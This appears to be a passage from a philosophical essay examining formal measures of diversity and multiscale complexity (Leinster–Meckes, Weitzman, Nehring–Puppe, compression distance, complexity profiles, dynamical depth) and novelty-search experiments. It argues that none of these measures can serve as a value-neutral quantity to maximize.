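They start from the policy researcher Andy Stirling's definition, which divides diversity into three components. *Variety* is the number of categories in a collection, *balance* is how evenly its members are spread across them, and *disparity* is how much the categories differ. The rodent and frog are more diverse than the rodent and marsupial only because their disparity is greater.

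To measure variety and balance, we first have to decide which things belong in the same category. To measure disparity, we need a similarity function, a rule for how alike any two things are. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* notes that researchers have no unified method for measuring diversity. An ecologist can pick whichever measure suits the study, but if diversity is good in itself, the choice of measure determines which worlds are better.

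### The most diverse mix of three kinds

The mathematicians Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised a family of measures that takes account of all three components. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, describe a collection by the share pᵢ of each kind and the similarity Zᵢⱼ between each two kinds, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. They then define the ordinariness of a kind as its average similarity to a randomly chosen member of the collection:

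(Zp)ᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + … + Zᵢₙpₙ

A kind is ordinary if it is common, or if things like it are common. Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness of the members, and a number *q*, called the order, sets the type of average:

D_q = ( Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1) )^(1/(1−q))

Low orders give rare kinds more weight. If the kinds have nothing in common, order 0 just counts them, while at infinite order only the commonest kind matters. At order 2 the average is the familiar one, and the formula becomes

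D₂ = 1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

which is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two members drawn at random.

Suppose there are three kinds in equal shares. A and B are 0.9 similar, and C has no similarity to either. Two random draws give nine equally likely ordered pairs. Three of them pair a kind with itself (similarity 1), two pair A with B (0.9), and four pair C with A or B (0). The expected similarity is 4.8/9, so the diversity, which is its reciprocal, is about 1.88.

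| Shares of A, B and C | Score if we ignore similarity | Score if A and B are 0.9 similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1.88 |
| 10/39, 10/39, 19/39 (about 0.26, 0.26, 0.49) | 2.71 | 2.05 |

Each row shows the best mix under one of the two assumptions. Equal shares are best if we ignore similarity, but if we take it into account, C should make up nearly half the collection because A and B are almost the same. A score of 2.05 means the collection is about as diverse as one with two completely different kinds in equal numbers.

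Different orders can rank the same two collections differently. A bird community with one dominant species and three rare ones is more diverse than an even mix of three species at order 0, but less diverse at high orders. But Leinster and Meckes proved that for any list of kinds and any symmetric similarity function (A is as similar to B as B is to A), at least one mix of those kinds has the highest diversity at every order.

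The three kinds show why. In the best mix, A, B and C all have an ordinariness of 19/39. Every type of average gives the same result when the numbers are equal, so this mix scores 2.05 at every order. For any other mix, the score falls or stays the same as the order rises. If a mix with equal ordinariness is the best at order 0, no other mix can beat it at a higher order. Leinster and Meckes showed that such a mix always exists. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out that one can find it by maximizing diversity at whichever order above 0 is easiest.

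People who disagree about how much rare kinds matter can therefore agree on the best mix, though not on how to rank the other mixes. But they first have to agree on which kinds are similar. If A and C were the similar pair, the best mix would give B the largest share.

The most diverse mix can also leave a kind out entirely. Suppose two cultures have nothing in common, and a third, which grew out of contact between them, is 0.6 similar to each. The most diverse mix is half of each parent culture and none of the third. Adding a few members of the third culture lowers the score because they resemble everyone else. Leinster and Meckes defend results like this with a forest of one oak species and many pine species, where removing a pine species makes room for less ordinary trees. They add that anyone who thinks the distinctions between species are very valuable should build that into the model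 by choosing low similarities. This is reasonable advice for an ecologist, but in a theory of value it means that someone has to decide how much the third culture's distinctness matters before using the formula to judge whether the culture should exist.

These measures also depend only on each kind's share of the total. If half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity doesn't change. Likewise, a village and a galaxy with the same mix of lives are equally diverse, so a theory that uses such a measure needs something else to rank the galaxy as better.

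### Weitzman's index and Livermore's version of it

The economist Martin Weitzman took a different approach, in which adding a new kind never lowers the score. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built the diversity of a collection out of the distances between pairs of its members. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, restates the rule. Let d(i, S∖i) be the distance from member *i* to its nearest neighbour in the rest of the collection *S*. Then

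V(S) = max over i in S of { V(S∖i) + d(i, S∖i) }

where a single thing on its own has some fixed value. In words, remove one member, add its distance from its nearest neighbour to the diversity of what remains, and choose the member that makes the total largest.

If three things lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, their diversity is 3, leaving out the fixed value. Removing the middle thing first gives a total of 3, because the remaining pair scores 2 and the middle thing is a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour. Removing either end first gives only 2, and the rule uses the larger total.

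Livermore proposes using Weitzman's index to measure the diversity of experience, but describes a different calculation. He starts with a random member, adds the one nearest to it, then the one nearest to either of those, and so on, summing the distances at each step. For the three points, this gives 1 + 1 = 2 wherever we start.

Livermore's procedure and Weitzman's index agree if, among any three things, the two largest distances are equal. This holds for an idealized evolutionary tree, where distance is the time since two species had a common ancestor. There is no obvious reason why it should hold for experiences, so the difference matters for Livermore's purpose. For three lives at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1, both calculations give 2. Adding a fourth life at the centre, about 0.58 from each corner, raises Weitzman's index to at least 2.58. Livermore's procedure instead links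 each corner to the centre and gives only 1.73, so adding a new kind of life counts as making the world less diverse.

Weitzman's own rule is odd too. The economists Nehring and Puppe object in *Diversity* that it lets a thing add more diversity to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it. One would expect novelty to become harder to achieve as more things exist. In the example of the three points on a line, adding the thing at 2 increases diversity by 1 if only the thing at 1 exists, but by 2 if the things at 0 and 1 both exist, although its nearest neighbour is equally close in both cases.

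### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe's alternative gives each attribute a weight and measures a collection's diversity as the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. An attribute counts once, however many members share it. As a collection grows, the diversity that a given new member would add can therefore shrink but cannot increase.

They illustrate the idea with whales, rhinos and sharks. Whales and rhinos are mammals, whales and sharks live in the ocean, and each animal also has attributes of its own. The weights below are invented so that each animal is worth 6 by itself.

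| | Taxonomy matters most | Habitat matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "mammal" | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of "ocean-living" | 1 | 4 |
| Whale's own attributes | 1 | 1 |
| Rhino's own attributes | 2 | 5 |
| Shark's own attributes | 5 | 2 |
| Diversity of whale and rhino | 8 | 11 |
| Diversity of whale and shark | 11 | 8 |

Someone who has already saved the whale should save the shark under the first set of weights and the rhino under the second. Both sets apply to the same animals, and learning more about the animals won't show which set is correct, because the disagreement is about which facts matter.

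Attributes can also capture things that distances between pairs miss. Nehring and Puppe describe objects by four yes-or-no features, written as strings of zeros and ones. One collection contains 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110. Another replaces the last string with 1001. In both collections, every two strings differ in exactly two places, so any measure based only on the number of differences between pairs, including Weitzman's, scores the two collections equally. But only the first collection has a string with a one in the second position. If a one there meant the ability to hear, only that collection would include someone who can hear.

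This extra detail requires many weights. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes to weight, one for each group of objects that might have something in common. For 20 objects that is over a million. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by allowing only attributes that fit a pattern. They would allow "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" but exclude "weighs an odd number of grams", and they would exclude "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" as artificial. These exclusions seem sensible, but they presuppose a view about which resemblances are real.

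### The ugly duckling and the random pages

Counting every attribute equally does not remove the need to judge which differences matter. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that it makes everything equally similar to everything else. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

The proof is short for three objects. Call them the first swan, the second swan and the duckling. For this purpose a predicate, or possible description, is just a division of the three into those it is true of and those it isn't. Each object can fall on either side, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates. They are true of:

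- nothing
- the first swan only
- the second swan only
- the duckling only
- both swans
- the first swan and the duckling
- the second swan and the duckling
- all three

The two swans share exactly two predicates, "both swans" and "all three". Each swan also shares exactly two with the duckling, so all three pairs are equally alike. By the same reasoning, any two of *n* objects share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

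The theorem shows that the swans resemble each other more than they resemble the duckling only if we give some predicates more weight than others. It is natural to give "is a swan" more weight because it seems like a real description, while "is either the first swan or the duckling" seems like a trick, and the theorem allows this. Preferring short descriptions doesn't avoid the choice, because a language could have a single word for "the first swan or the duckling" and need a long phrase for "swan".

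A better reply is that the weights come from nature, since some properties, such as mass or being a mammal, explain far more than others. That may be a good reason to use them in science, but the properties that explain most are not always those whose variety seems worth having. For example, the ink of a comic poem is physically much like the ink of a tragic one, and physics gives no reason to care more about the difference between the poems than about a difference in the weight of their paper.

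The theorem is awkward for anyone who values diversity as such. If we give every attribute a weight of 1 in Nehring and Puppe's formula, any one of the three birds scores 4, any two score 6, and all three score 7. The score depends only on the number of distinct objects, so a thousand different pages of random letters would be exactly as diverse as a thousand different poems.

More discriminating measures can make this worse. Suppose similarity is the share of positions at which two pages have the same letter. Two random pages agree at about one position in 26. Two English poems agree at about one in 15, because English uses some letters much more than others. The table applies the order-2 formula to a thousand pages in equal shares. The reader's numbers are invented and assume he finds any two random pages 0.99 similar and any two poems 0.2 similar.

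| Similarity function | A thousand random pages | A thousand poems |
|---|---|---|
| Different pages have nothing in common | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of matching letters | about 25 | about 15 |
| A reader's impression | about 1 | about 5 |

The same random pages can count as a thousand kinds or as one, and score higher or lower than the poems, depending on the similarity function. The diversity formula is the same in every row, so excluding noise depends entirely on that function. Noise was also the degenerate optimum for Kolmogorov complexity.

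### Looking for a neutral measure

Baum and Owe's maximization box, which makes its contents as diverse as possible, would need one of these similarity functions. Ideally, the function wouldn't depend on anyone's tastes, and researchers have several candidates.

Genetic distance is the most established measure of difference. Weitzman used it to set priorities for protecting the world's 15 species of crane, with distances roughly proportional to the number of mismatches in their DNA. He estimated how much a small improvement in each species' chance of survival would add to the expected diversity of cranes, and scaled the results to add up to 100. The whooping crane, with a 35 percent chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years, scored only 4.5 because it has four close relatives. The sandhill crane, with a 1 percent chance, scored 11.1 because it has no close relatives.

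These priorities depend on treating DNA as the relevant difference. Weitzman said he used DNA mainly because biologists had measured it, and only secondarily because it might be better in principle. He thought physical or behavioural differences would also fit the theory if someone could quantify them, and he told critics who disliked his distance measure to propose a better one. That is fair advice for conservation, where somebody has to act, but it is less help in deciding what is good in itself. Genetic distance counts mutations that make no difference to how an animal lives, and it would assign almost no value to the variety of human cultures, since people everywhere have nearly the same DNA.

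Even if we agree on the distance between two things, we still have to decide how similar that makes them. Leinster and Meckes mention a common way to convert distance into similarity, Z = e^(−d), under which a distance of 0.105 gives a similarity of 0.9. If we measure the same distance in units a tenth as long, it becomes 1.05 and the similarity drops to 0.35. In the example of A, B and C, this would raise the highest possible diversity from 2.05 to 2.48. So the choice of units, which would be harmless in physics, changes how much it matters whether both A and B exist.

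A more general candidate comes from computer science. Paul Vitányi and others developed compression distance, which can compare any two files, whether they hold genomes, novels or music. Let C(x) be the length of file *x* after compression, and C(xy) the length when we compress *x* and *y* together. Then

distance(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two files have a lot in common, a compressor can reuse parts of one to describe the other, so the compression distance between them is small. The ideal version replaces the compressor with Kolmogorov complexity and can detect any regularity that a program could exploit. This is probably as close to neutral as a similarity function can get.

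Unfortunately, compression distance strongly favours noise. Suppose two unrelated random pages each compress to 1,000 bytes. Neither helps to describe the other, so together they take 2,000 bytes, and the distance is (2,000 − 1,000)/1,000 = 1, which is about as large as it can be. Two sonnets that compress to 600 bytes each and 1,100 together are only 0.83 apart. Compression distance also gives a byte that determines whether the hero dies no more weight than one that determines the colour of his hat. The choice of compressor matters in practice too, because an ordinary one finds repeated phrases but would treat a novel and its translation as almost unrelated.

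Livermore's measure applies to experience, which at least excludes unread pages. He suggests representing an experience as a distribution over all the features an experience could have, and comparing two distributions with a standard quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(f) log₂( P(f) / Q(f) )

summed over the features *f*. Because KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) can differ, he uses a symmetrical version, such as their sum.

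The divergence between two experiences depends on which features we list. Suppose two people each spend half the morning listening to music and half in conversation. If the only features are "music" and "conversation", the divergence is zero. If we divide music into jazz and opera, and one person's morning is 40 percent jazz and 10 percent opera while the other's is the reverse, the symmetrical divergence is 1.2 bits. We could go on dividing until no two mornings were alike. The divergence is also infinite if one experience has a feature that the other lacks, so a single new sensation could make a world infinitely diverse unless the theory adds a correction. Livermore also has to choose whether to compare moments, lives or whole towns.

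He doesn't expect anyone to calculate this index soon, but he thinks it can still guide rough judgements. Few people would dispute that two horses have more similar experiences than a horse and a cat, or that a horse and a cat have more similar experiences than a horse and an octopus. It is harder to agree when the differences are of several kinds, such as whether a monk's life differs more from a soldier's than a blind person's does from a sighted person's. We could ask many people for their impressions, or train a program on their answers, but that would make the judgement easier to apply without making it neutral.

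Baumgärtner (2007), in *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements*, rejects the conventional view that scientists can measure biodiversity neutrally before asking what it is worth. The examples here support him, and the same reasoning applies to other kinds of diversity. Bocchi, in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices*, argues that the general idea of biodiversity can still be useful even though there are many rival measures. But a theorist who values diversity can't treat it as a quantity to be maximized that exists independently of value judgements.

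A defender of complexity could try to use complexity itself to define the similarity function. Suppose two things differ only to the extent that producing one, given the other, takes a long computation. Random pages would then count as nearly identical, because random strings are shallow. Two symphonies might differ a great deal, because each is the product of a long and largely separate history. Complexity would then help determine which differences count, and the theory would exclude noise without a separate assumption that noise is worthless.

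It would also reintroduce the problem of the ledgers. Having one blockchain ledger doesn't help compute an unrelated one, so the two would be very far apart, and a thousand unread ledgers would make a highly diverse world. To rule that out, the theory would have to give the difference between two symphonies more weight than the difference between two ledgers, and a program's running time gives no reason to do so.

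## Asking for structure at every scale

A defender of complexity could require structure at many scales at once instead of looking for the right similarity function. A novel has letters, words, scenes and a plot, and a forest has leaves, trees, clearings and valleys. This requirement would rule out random pages, which have detail only at the finest scale, and a single huge pattern with no smaller structure inside it.

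Physicists compare scales by coarse-graining, which means describing something again in less detail. For example, we can coarse-grain a black-and-white picture by dividing it into two-by-two blocks of pixels, replacing each block with its average shade, and then repeating the process on the result. A photo of a hillside loses the grass first, then the bushes, and keeps the outline of the hill longest. A picture of random dots turns almost uniformly grey within a few steps. A gas at rest behaves like the random dots, because once we average over enough molecules, we have little left to describe except its temperature and pressure.

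A system can be midway between order and randomness without being complex. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, give the example of a box containing a crystal and a gas. The box as a whole is moderately disordered, but we wouldn't normally call it complex. They think complexity depends on how the parts of a system are related at different scales.

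### Information shared by many parts

Allen and colleagues define scale as the number of parts that act together. One investor selling a few shares is small-scale behaviour, while thousands selling in a panic is large-scale behaviour. Their complexity profile, an index from Bar-Yam's earlier work, gives the amount of information C(k) that at least *k* parts share. For a system of three parts, count the bits needed to describe each part by itself and call the total H₁. Let H₂ be the total for the three possible pairs, and H₃ the number of bits needed to describe all three parts together. Then:

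C(1) = H₃

C(2) = H₂ − 2H₃

C(3) = H₁ − H₂ + H₃

Suppose each part is a single bit. If the bits are independent, any pair takes 2 bits to describe and all three take 3, so the profile is 3, 0, 0. If all three are copies of one bit, 1 bit describes any selection of them, so the profile is 1, 1, 1. If two bits are independent and the third is a parity bit, which is 1 when exactly one of the others is 1, any pair takes 2 bits to describe and so do all three, so the profile is 2, 2, −1.

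The odd-looking −1 corrects an overcount. Any two bits in the parity system are independent, but once we know the third, each determines the other. Each of the three pairs therefore shares one bit, given the third. That adds up to 3 bits, but the system contains only 2 bits of information, so the −1 brings the total to 2.

All three profiles add up to 3. The total always equals the sum of the information in each part taken separately, however the parts are related. Allen and colleagues call this sum rule a conservation law. They also propose a second index, which measures how much information about the parts each extra bit of description provides, and its total is fixed in the same way. With the same parts, more structure at one scale therefore means less at another, and a theory of value needs to weight the scales by how much they matter. The last three columns show the weighted totals for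 three choices of weights.

| System | C(1), C(2), C(3) | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 3, 0, 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Two copies and a free bit | 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Two free bits and a parity bit | 2, 2, −1 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Three copies | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Noise ranks highest if small scales get the most weight, and copies rank highest if large scales do. If middle scales get the most weight, the top rank goes to the parity bit, which works like the check digit on a bar code.

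Requiring structure at every scale, taken literally, favours the repetition that valuing variety was meant to prevent. The requirement seems close to ranking each system by the lowest number in its profile, which would avoid weights. Copies come out highest under this ranking because three numbers that add up to 3 can't all be above 1, and only copying gets them all to 1. Similarly, among libraries of a million equally complex books, the library with the highest minimum holds a million copies of one book.

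This happens because information shared by a million books also counts as shared by at least two. A defender could count only the information that exactly *k* parts share. Copies would then do badly at every scale but the largest, while a hierarchy would do well.

But the hierarchy can consist of noise. Imagine eight books, each with four chapters of 1,000 random bits. The first chapter is the same in all eight books, the second is the same within each group of four, the third is the same within each pair, and the fourth is unique to each book. If we multiply the information in each version of a chapter by the number of books that share it, and add up the versions, each of the four chapters contributes 8,000. The collection therefore has perfectly balanced structure at four scales, even though its text is meaningless.

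*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) suggests that researchers could relax the sum rule, but that some trade-off would have to remain, because large-scale structure requires less freedom at small scales. In a marching band, for instance, the players can't each choose their own steps. An agent that is free to add parts can raise the total, but random parts raise it too, because, according to *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015), the profiles of two independent systems add up.

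Someone also has to decide what the parts are and how much each one counts. Allen and colleagues suggest that an analyst might weight a physical body by its mass or a bank by its assets. These weights are reasonable for studying planets or markets, but a theory of value that weighted people by their mass or assets would be absurd.

### Averaging a picture

Bagrov, Iakovlev and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-scale structural complexity of natural patterns*, turn coarse-graining into a single score. They average a picture in blocks, again and again, to produce a stack of ever blurrier versions. They then compare each version with the next, pixel by pixel, after enlarging the blurrier one to the same size. The complexity at step *k* is half the average squared difference:

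Cₖ = ½ × average of (version k − version k+1)²

The score is the sum of Cₖ over all the steps. If pixels run from −1 for black to 1 for white, the score can't exceed 0.5.

Three landscape photos scored 0.08, 0.14 and 0.27, and three photos of walls scored 0.11, 0.28 and 0.50. Bagrov and colleagues think the scores fit the intuition that a wall of irregular stones is more complex than regular brickwork. They also photographed a drop of dye dissolving in water, in six separate trials. The score rose quickly while the dye formed swirls, then fell slowly and unevenly as the water became uniform. In a simulated magnet, the score changed fastest at a temperature of 2.26 in the model's units, close to the exact value of 2.269 at which the magnet loses its order.

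These are good results for such a simple method, and others have since extended it. *Graph structural complexity* (2024) adapts it to networks, and *Multi-scale structural complexity as a quantitative measure of visual complexity* (2024) compares its scores with people's judgements of how complex images are. But none of this work was meant to find out which patterns are good, and the score has serious problems as something to maximize.

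Bagrov and colleagues wanted a measure that gives low scores to both trivial order and complete disorder. But their simulated magnet still scores high at high temperatures, when it is random. They point out that nearly all of this score comes from the finest scale, which a viewer can barely make out, and that without that scale the random magnet scores below the critical one. Ignoring the finest scale works for their magnets, but an agent trying to maximize the score could enlarge every random dot to a block of two pixels by two. The noise would then survive the first averaging step and again score almost 0.5.

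The formula has a more basic problem. When we average in blocks, the differences between successive versions add up to

C = ½ × (average squared pixel in the original − average squared pixel in the blurriest version)

If we keep averaging until one pixel is left, the arrangement of the original pixels doesn't affect the total score. Any picture that is half black and half white scores 0.5, whether it is a woodcut, a checkerboard or the woodcut's pixels in random order. So the total can't show whether a picture has structure at many scales.

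To find that out, we have to look at how the score is distributed across scales, as Bagrov and colleagues do. They found that a magnet at its critical temperature has complexity spread fairly evenly over all the scales. But requiring both a high total and an even spread would not be enough for a theory of value, because a very dull picture meets both conditions perfectly. The picture is a square divided into quarters, each filled with a black-and-white checkerboard, with squares 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide respectively. Each averaging step turns one more quarter grey, starting with the finest checkerboard, and adds 0.125 to the score. The total is 0.5, and no picture can have a higher total or a more even spread over four scales.

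One could object that each part of this picture has structure at only one scale. Laying the four checkerboards on top of one another, each at a quarter of its full contrast, gives every region structure at all four scales. This produces a simple fractal, a pattern that repeats at different sizes. Each scale contributes the same amount, about 0.03. The total is lower, at 0.125, but still higher than the score of one of the landscapes.

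### Levels of self-maintenance

Both measures so far describe patterns, whether or not those patterns involve any activity. Deacon and Koutroufinis (2014), in *Complexity and Dynamical Depth*, think such measures miss the difference between organisms and machines. They point out that a living frog takes less information to describe than "frog soup", the same molecules mixed at random in a solution, because the frog is full of regularities. (They also wrongly claim that Bennett's logical depth favours randomness.) Their alternative, dynamical depth, counts nested levels of organized activity.

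The first level contains processes that simply run down, such as a gas spreading through a container or a clock unwinding. The second contains processes that form patterns while something outside drives them. For example, when we heat a thin layer of oil from below, the moving liquid forms hexagons, which disappear when we turn off the heat. The third contains systems whose processes maintain one another, such as living cells.

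Deacon and Koutroufinis put every existing computer on the first level of dynamical depth, because gears could in principle do the same operations. Dynamical depth therefore handles the unread ledgers better than logical depth does. A planet of mining hardware would rank below a pan of hot oil, as would noise and the tile catalogue. But a conscious computer of the current kind, if one is possible, would also rank below the oil.

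The third level is also easy to reach. Deacon describes a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen, in which two catalysts help to produce each other and a by-product assembles into a shell around them. If the shell breaks, the contents can react and build a new one, and sometimes several. An ocean containing only these self-repairing capsules would still rank as high as a bacterium and above every existing machine.

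Dynamical depth has no highest level. When single-celled slime moulds run short of food, they gather into a slug that moves as one body, which Deacon and Koutroufinis tentatively describe as a step from a fourth level to a fifth. An agent maximizing dynamical depth could try to add further levels by getting slugs to join into larger self-maintaining bodies, and those into still larger ones. The definition doesn't require any of these bodies to feel anything, and it doesn't favour creatures that people like. A tapeworm and a frog both consist of living cells that keep one another alive, so they presumably have similar depth.

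Deacon and Koutroufinis were trying to explain what makes life distinctive, and none of this counts against dynamical depth as an account of life. As an account of value, however, it comes close to implying that self-maintaining systems are good and more elaborate ones are better. The first claim resembles Rolston's view that an organism has a good of its own, which does not depend on how many levels it has.

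### Kinds, amounts and whole lives

Even without a formula, people who want variety at several levels have to decide how much to give up at one level to gain more at another. Baum and Owe consider a collection of 100 objects. Making every object a different kind would give the most variety, but the overall pattern would be uniform, with one object of each kind. They would rather have about 80 to 90 kinds, so that some kinds are more common than others. With three objects, they would choose three different kinds.

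The table shows how many different amounts are possible for a given number of kinds.

| Kinds among 100 objects | Most different amounts possible | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | one of each |
| 90 | 5 | 86 kinds with one member, and one kind each with 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| 85 | 6 | 80 kinds with one member, and one kind each with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| 22 | 13 | 10 kinds with one member, and one kind each with 2, 3 and so on up to 13 |

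Giving up the first 10 kinds adds four more amounts, while giving up another 63 after the first 15 adds only seven. That may be part of why a number of kinds in the eighties seems attractive. But someone who cared more about the overall pattern could choose 22 kinds, and Baum and Owe say that their range is "not precisely derived". They treat connections in the same way. In a small system they would link everything to everything else, but in a large one they would remove some links so that some parts are more connected than others.

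It is also unclear at what scale this should stop. If a museum has a thousand rooms, each with the same pattern of 85 kinds, the rooms are uniform in a way that the objects in each room are not. We could fix this by giving some rooms fewer kinds, and if there were a thousand museums, we could vary the museums as well. Each correction makes some rooms or museums less varied inside, and we can't infer from Baum and Owe's preference about 100 objects how much of that to accept.

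Livermore raises the same issue for experiences. Abe, Betty and Caleb each have three experiences, drawn from the kinds X, Y and Z. In Left World, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. In Right World, all three have X, Y and Z. Each kind occurs three times in each world, and Livermore stipulates that total wellbeing is the same in both.

We can measure the variety of experiences in bits and separate the part within lives from the part due to differences between lives.

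| Where we look for variety | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| All nine experiences together | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Within each life, on average | 1.14 | 1.58 |
| Between lives | 0.44 | 0 |

The worlds tie if we pool the experiences, Right World wins if we want each life to be varied, and Left World wins if we want lives to differ from one another. Variety within lives and variety between them add up to the same total in both worlds, so the world with more of one has less of the other, much as in the three-bit systems.

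Livermore compares whole lives because, he argues, a single experience is hard to isolate from the rest of a person's life, whereas the boundary between two people is clear. That is a sensible reason for using lives as the unit, but it doesn't show that differences between lives matter more than variety within them. He also notes that Abe, Betty and Caleb could be towns instead of people. We could count every level instead of choosing one, but we would then need to decide how much each matters.

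### Layers that depend on one another

A defender could say that the checkerboards and the random chapters are poor counterexamples because their layers are unrelated. Perhaps value requires scales that depend on each other, as they do in a novel, where one word in a letter can change the plot and the plot determines which words belong in the letter.

The Bitcoin ledger already has something like this. The software scrambles payments in pairs, then scrambles pairs of the results, until a single number summarizes the block. Each block also contains a number computed from the block before it. If someone alters an old payment, the summary of its block no longer matches, and neither does the link to the next block. So the ledger has fine detail, intermediate groups and a long-range order, all of which depend on each other, even if nobody reads it.

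Requiring structure at many scales rules out some degenerate optima. Plain noise fails under any sensible version of the requirement, and identical copies fail if the theory counts each scale separately. But the optima that remain are just as empty and take only slightly longer to describe. Adding conditions about form is unlikely to change that, because random numbers can meet them as easily as a story can.

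The extra scales don't seem to add value of their own either. Suppose a city replaces its house numbers with random codes, so that all the houses in a district share some digits, those on the same street share a few more, and each house has some of its own. If the residents find their way around as easily as before and never notice the pattern, it is hard to see how the city is better.

The requirement is more plausible if it applies to experience. Someone who follows a symphony hears the notes, the phrases and the shape of each movement, and this may be part of what makes listening worthwhile. But an elaborate torment, such as the prisoner's in the objection to the experience gate, could also have structure at every scale.

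## What programs that search for novelty have shown

The maximization box and the genie are imaginary, but programmers have been building software that searches for variety since at least 2008. Their experiments show what programs select in practice when their formal target is diversity.

The software comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program usually starts with random candidate solutions, scores each by its progress towards a goal, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. This fails when reaching the goal requires moving away from it at first. For example, you have to push your fingers together to escape a Chinese finger trap, and a program that rewarded only pulling them apart would never find that solution.

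### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, ignored the goal and rewarded candidates only for behaving unlike earlier ones. Their method, novelty search, repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these are the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the other current candidates and an archive of past discoveries, and average its distances from the *k* nearest.
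3. If the average is above a threshold, store the candidate in the archive.
4. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest averages.

If μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of a candidate *x*, its novelty is

ρ(x) = ( dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ) ) / k

The maze experiments used squared distances. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 4 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 3 metres scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1, while one that stops at 10 metres scores (36 + 64)/2 = 50. Once several robots have stopped near 10 metres, another robot that stops there gets a low score.

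Lehman and Stanley bred small neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes with dead ends close to the exit. They compared novelty search with a program that rewarded robots for stopping near the exit, and with one that chose parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-driven search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
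| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, the goal-driven program kept breeding robots that got stuck in dead ends. Novelty search did not reward robots for stopping in the same dead end as earlier ones, so it went on to breed robots that stopped elsewhere.

The last row is the most relevant to a theory of value. With two walls gone, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and score well by stopping somewhere new, without learning anything about mazes. This result suggests that novelty search had done well in the closed maze because the robots had so few other places to go. It isn't evidence that goals beat novelty, since the goal-driven program did no better.

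Someone who thinks variety is good in itself could reply that solving mazes is irrelevant. Lehman and Stanley were testing variety as a means, and no experiment of that kind can settle whether it is also an end. But this reply implies that robots scattered across a plain, each in a slightly different spot, are a good outcome, unless there is some reason why differences in stopping place don't count.

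Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped and ignored their routes, because the goal was to reach a certain location. Novelty search never used the position of the exit, but they designed its distance measure with the exit in mind. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

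The amount of detail mattered much less. Recording a robot's position 200 times along its route worked about as well as recording it once. When the maze was divided into a grid of 16 squares and all robots in a square were treated as the same, the search was about three times slower but still usually succeeded. Lehman and Stanley suggest grouping behaviours that differ only in ways unrelated to the objective, which requires having an objective.

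They also argue that novelty search produces complexity as a by-product, because it uses up the limited number of simple ways to behave. Once a two-legged robot has fallen over in every way it can, for example, it has to stay upright to do something new. In the medium maze, however, novelty search found simpler networks than goal-driven search did, averaging about 25 connections against 67. This may be partly because novelty search finished in a third of the time, and networks in these experiments tend to gain connections as evolution continues.

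### Novelty above a floor

Rewarding novelty only in candidates that pass a minimum test is one way to stop a search from wandering. Lehman and Stanley proposed this method, minimal-criterion novelty search, in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They observed that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, surviving and reproducing, and that evolution finds many ways to do so. The method combines diversity with satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

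The new version solved two mazes more consistently than either plain novelty search or goal-driven search. But a candidate just below the floor scores no better than those far below it, so if nothing in the starting population passes, the program has no guidance towards anything that would. A strict floor can also eliminate candidates that fail but would have had successful descendants, which is the finger-trap problem again.

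A minimum requirement can even replace the distance measure. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), mazes and the robots that navigate them evolve together. A single run produced a broad range of mazes, along with robots that could solve them, although the program never measured how different any two behaviours were and kept no archive of novel ones. This is encouraging for a theorist who can't find a neutral similarity function.

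The difficulty then lies in choosing the floor, the minimal criterion a creature must meet to reproduce. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes Earth's floor as one of a vast range of possibilities. In Chromaria, an artificial world, a creature reproduces if it plants itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. That floor can produce a varied population of well-matched creatures, but it is hard to see why matching the ground would make a creature's existence more worthwhile. Tapeworms meet Earth's floor, so it isn't obviously a better guide to which creatures' existence is worthwhile.

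### The best of every kind

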